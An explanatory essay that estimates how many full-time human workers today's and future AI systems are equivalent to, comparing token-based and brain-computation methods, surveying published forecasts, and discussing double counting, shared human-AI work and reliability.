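Combining the two gave a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. To convert this into human workers, Denain and colleagues used a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, which is roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

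They also used tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically wrote between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the estimated workforce to between 2.4 and 24 million. Their final estimate, which combines both approaches, is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

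Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents by December 2025. If half of them served users and the other assumptions stayed the same, the 7 million would rise to nearly 13 million.

Chan and colleagues take their figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues built at METR. Sixty-one human experts worked on these problems for eight hours at a time, and AI agents wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. So the agents used 500,000 tokens to do a little less than a day of expert work, on problems much shorter than most research projects.

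The agents used models from 2024. Newer models would solve more of the problems, but they may also generate many more tokens. GPT-6 Astra can use about 23,000 tokens to reason before one answer, and at that rate 500,000 tokens would cover only about 22 answers.

### Why the brain and token methods disagree

Denain and colleagues also applied the brain method to OpenAI's chips. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP a day by a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives about 100,000 brains. They describe this as roughly 500 times smaller than their own estimate of 7 million workers, although 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. Adjusting for working hours reduces the gap to roughly 20-fold, because each brain runs all day, the equivalent of three eight-hour workdays, while each worker does only one.

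Most of the remaining difference comes from how little computation today's models use. At 300 billion FLOP per token, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, a researcher-day of 500,000 tokens takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in eight hours, about 190 times as much. If the first AGI needed as much computation per workday as this estimate of the brain, the count would fall from 20 million researchers to about 100,000.

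Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. An error in this assumption could change the answer more than the tenfold uncertainty they allow in tokens per day. The token method is still the better starting point for near-term forecasts because it uses measurements of AI systems doing real tasks. The brain method is more useful for AGI designs that nobody has built yet, although it can barely narrow the answer to within a factor of 100.

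### Avoiding double counting

The token method divides the tokens that chips produce in a 24-hour day by the tokens for an eight-hour human workday, so the result already includes a factor of 3 for round-the-clock work. Full-time employees also have weekends off, so a forecaster can divide seven days of tokens by five workdays, which raises the estimate from 20 million to 28 million. Together, these two factors account for the whole advantage in hours (3 × 7/5 = 4.2). Multiplying the original 20 million by 4.2 would count the factor of 3 twice and give 84 million, three times too many.

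Higher serial speed also doesn't increase the total if a fixed number of chips runs fewer, faster instances. The table shows how a forecaster should treat each advantage.

| Advantage or cost | Brain method | Token method |
|---|---|---|
| Working day and night | Multiply by up to 4.2 | Multiply by 1.4 for weekends at most |
| Higher serial speed | Don't multiply, since a faster brain needs more FLOP/s | Don't multiply, since the daily tokens already include it |
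| No childhood, schooling or retirement | Multiply by 2.3 only when comparing with a whole population | The same |
| Smaller models for easy tasks | Multiply by the saving from routing | Multiply only if the token figures assume one large model for everything |
| Chips needed for developing new models | Subtract them | Already subtracted if the count covers only chips that serve users |

The usage figures for ChatGPT include replies from small models, so they already contain some of the saving from routing.

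To combine all the advantages, suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 instances of a large model, each writing 67 tokens a second without stopping. Each instance does an hour of an employee's work in half an hour. The company then starts giving easy tasks to a smaller model, which lets the same chips do 1.5 times as much work.

| Step | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| 1,000 instances, each counted as one worker | 1,000 |
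| Each works 168 hours a week instead of 40 (× 4.2) | 4,200 |
| Each does twice as much per hour (× 2) | 8,400 |
| Easy tasks go to a smaller model (× 1.5) | 12,600 |

Counting tokens gives the same result. Before routing, the instances write 5.8 billion tokens a day. An instance does an hour of human work in half an hour of writing, or about 120,000 tokens, so an eight-hour workday takes about 965,000. Dividing 5.8 billion by 965,000 gives 6,000 workdays each day, and multiplying by 7/5 to account for weekends gives 8,400 full-time workers. Someone who then multiplied by 4.2 for the longer hours and by 2 for the faster work would get about 71,000.

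If 43% of people have jobs, it would take a population of about 29,000 to supply 12,600 workers. Having no children or pensioners gives AI an advantage only in this comparison with a whole population, and it doesn't increase the instances' output. A fast mode that doubled the cost per token would deliver results sooner but halve the total to 6,300 workers.

### Published estimates

Several earlier forecasters assumed that the developer of the first human-level AI would reuse the computing power that trained it to run copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could get 1.8 million years of human work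 done in 2.4 months. Since 2.4 months is a fifth of a year, this is equivalent to 9 million people working at once.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its latest model in March 2027. Together they equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September the company has 300,000 copies of a better model that think about 50 times as fast as people. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 15 million people thinking at normal speed. This doesn't account for the AI's longer working hours, so a forecaster could also multiply by 4.2 to get 63 million.

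AI 2027's forecast assumes the world will have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. If chip sales continue their recent trend, manufacturers will have shipped about 130 million by then, though not all will be running.

Li and Bye (2026) give the largest recent estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They expect the supply of fast memory to limit AI chip production, so they used forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips companies could build. They then multiplied that estimate by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

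| Estimate | Method | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Training computation ÷ computation to run a copy | Several hundred million copies for a year | The developer spends as much computation on running the AI as it did on training it |
| Davidson, 2023 | Chips used for training ÷ FLOP/s per AGI | 100 million AGIs | Training takes 10³² FLOP over four months, each AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a tenth of the chips run AGIs |
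| Steinhardt, 2023 | Training computation converted into years of work | 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months | Copies work at five times human speed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Forecast of one company's chips and models | 300,000 copies at 50 times human thinking speed in September 2027 | AI research accelerates sharply during 2027 |
| Denain and colleagues, October 2025 | Tokens | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | Covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do |
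| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Tokens | 20 million researchers (2 to 200 million) | Expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Memory shipments × agents per chip | 140 to 700 million full-time workers | All the new hardware runs leading models without a break |

Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could support 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run than the leading models. These agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees (1.9 billion multiplied by 4.2). This is the largest headcount in the published estimates, but it compares only hours, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's.

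Much of the disagreement comes from what each forecaster counts. Chan and colleagues count one company's chips in 2026, while Li and Bye count nearly all the hardware the industry could build over three years. *Counting AGIs* notes that the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so adding 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling its workforce.

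Counts of agents actually running are much smaller. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 running at once. If each did as much per hour as an employee and never stopped, they would equal about 126,000 full-time workers. To convert the count into workers, a forecaster would need to know how much useful work each agent finished.

### When people and AI share the work

All these estimates become hard to interpret when AI can do only part of a job. Suppose ten programmers using AI produce as much as 30 would without it. The team produces 30 worker-equivalents, but there is no good answer to how many programmers the AI equals. The company would lose the output of 20 programmers if it took away the AI, and of all 30 if it took away the people and the AI couldn't work alone. These losses add up to 50, more than the team produces.

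Davidson gives a formula with the same problem, in which output equals the number of people multiplied by the number of AIs. Neither can produce anything without the other, so no way of dividing the credit between them is more correct than another.

The figures that AI companies publish don't show how many human workers their AI systems equal. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If 100 researchers were doing the remaining 74%, the AI's 26% would equal the work of 35 researchers only if people would have needed that much time to do it, and if the company would have paid for it at all. AI may have done many small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

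The number of tokens that equals a workday also depends on the job. Suppose a translator finishes 3,000 words a day, and a model can produce the same translation in 4,000 tokens without any written reasoning. OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens a day would then equal the output of 2.5 billion translators, compared with 20 million AI researchers on the same chips. A forecaster who wants one number has to decide what work the AI workers will do, and there is not enough demand for translation to occupy 2.5 billion translators.

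Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. One in five said AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. This shows that AI is replacing some of the tasks people do for one another, but a coworker who loses a few tasks a week usually still has a job.

A worker-equivalent would have a clearer meaning if AI could do a whole job. An employer could then count how many employees it would take to match the finished work of a group of AI instances. Even so, the result might not apply to a much larger group. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a report for Epoch AI that the value of millions of AI researchers may depend on how well people or AI can divide up the work and recombine the results.

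### What reliability does to the count

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much of a job AI can do alone. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the time at which it gives an 80% chance.

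In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. An employer could give the model tasks that take people most of a working day if it were acceptable for half of them to fail, but would have to keep to tasks of less than half an hour for the model to succeed 80% of the time.

If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% time horizon, or 93 minutes. The measured value is much shorter, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length. Dividing a five-hour job into 27-minute pieces therefore might not make it reliable. If each of the eleven pieces had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all succeeded without any corrections would be 9%.

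Time horizons have grown quickly since then. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Chan and colleagues note that the 50% time horizon used to double about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI could do half of the tasks that take experts several months.

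Failures reduce the number of workers that a given supply of tokens represents. Suppose one attempt at a day of research uses 500,000 tokens, a computer can recognise failures without using tokens, and every attempt has the same chance of success. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's 10¹³ tokens would complete 16 million days of research each day instead of 20 million. At 50%, they would complete 10 million. The loss would be much larger if the model kept failing at the same problems, because repeated attempts would use tokens without producing anything.

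Checking would reduce the count far more if people had to do it. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to find out whether an AI researcher's day of work is correct. Checking 20 million results a day would take 1.25 million people working full time. Denain and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 10,000 employees in total. If all of them did nothing but check results, they could get through 160,000 a day, less than 1% of the AI researchers' output.
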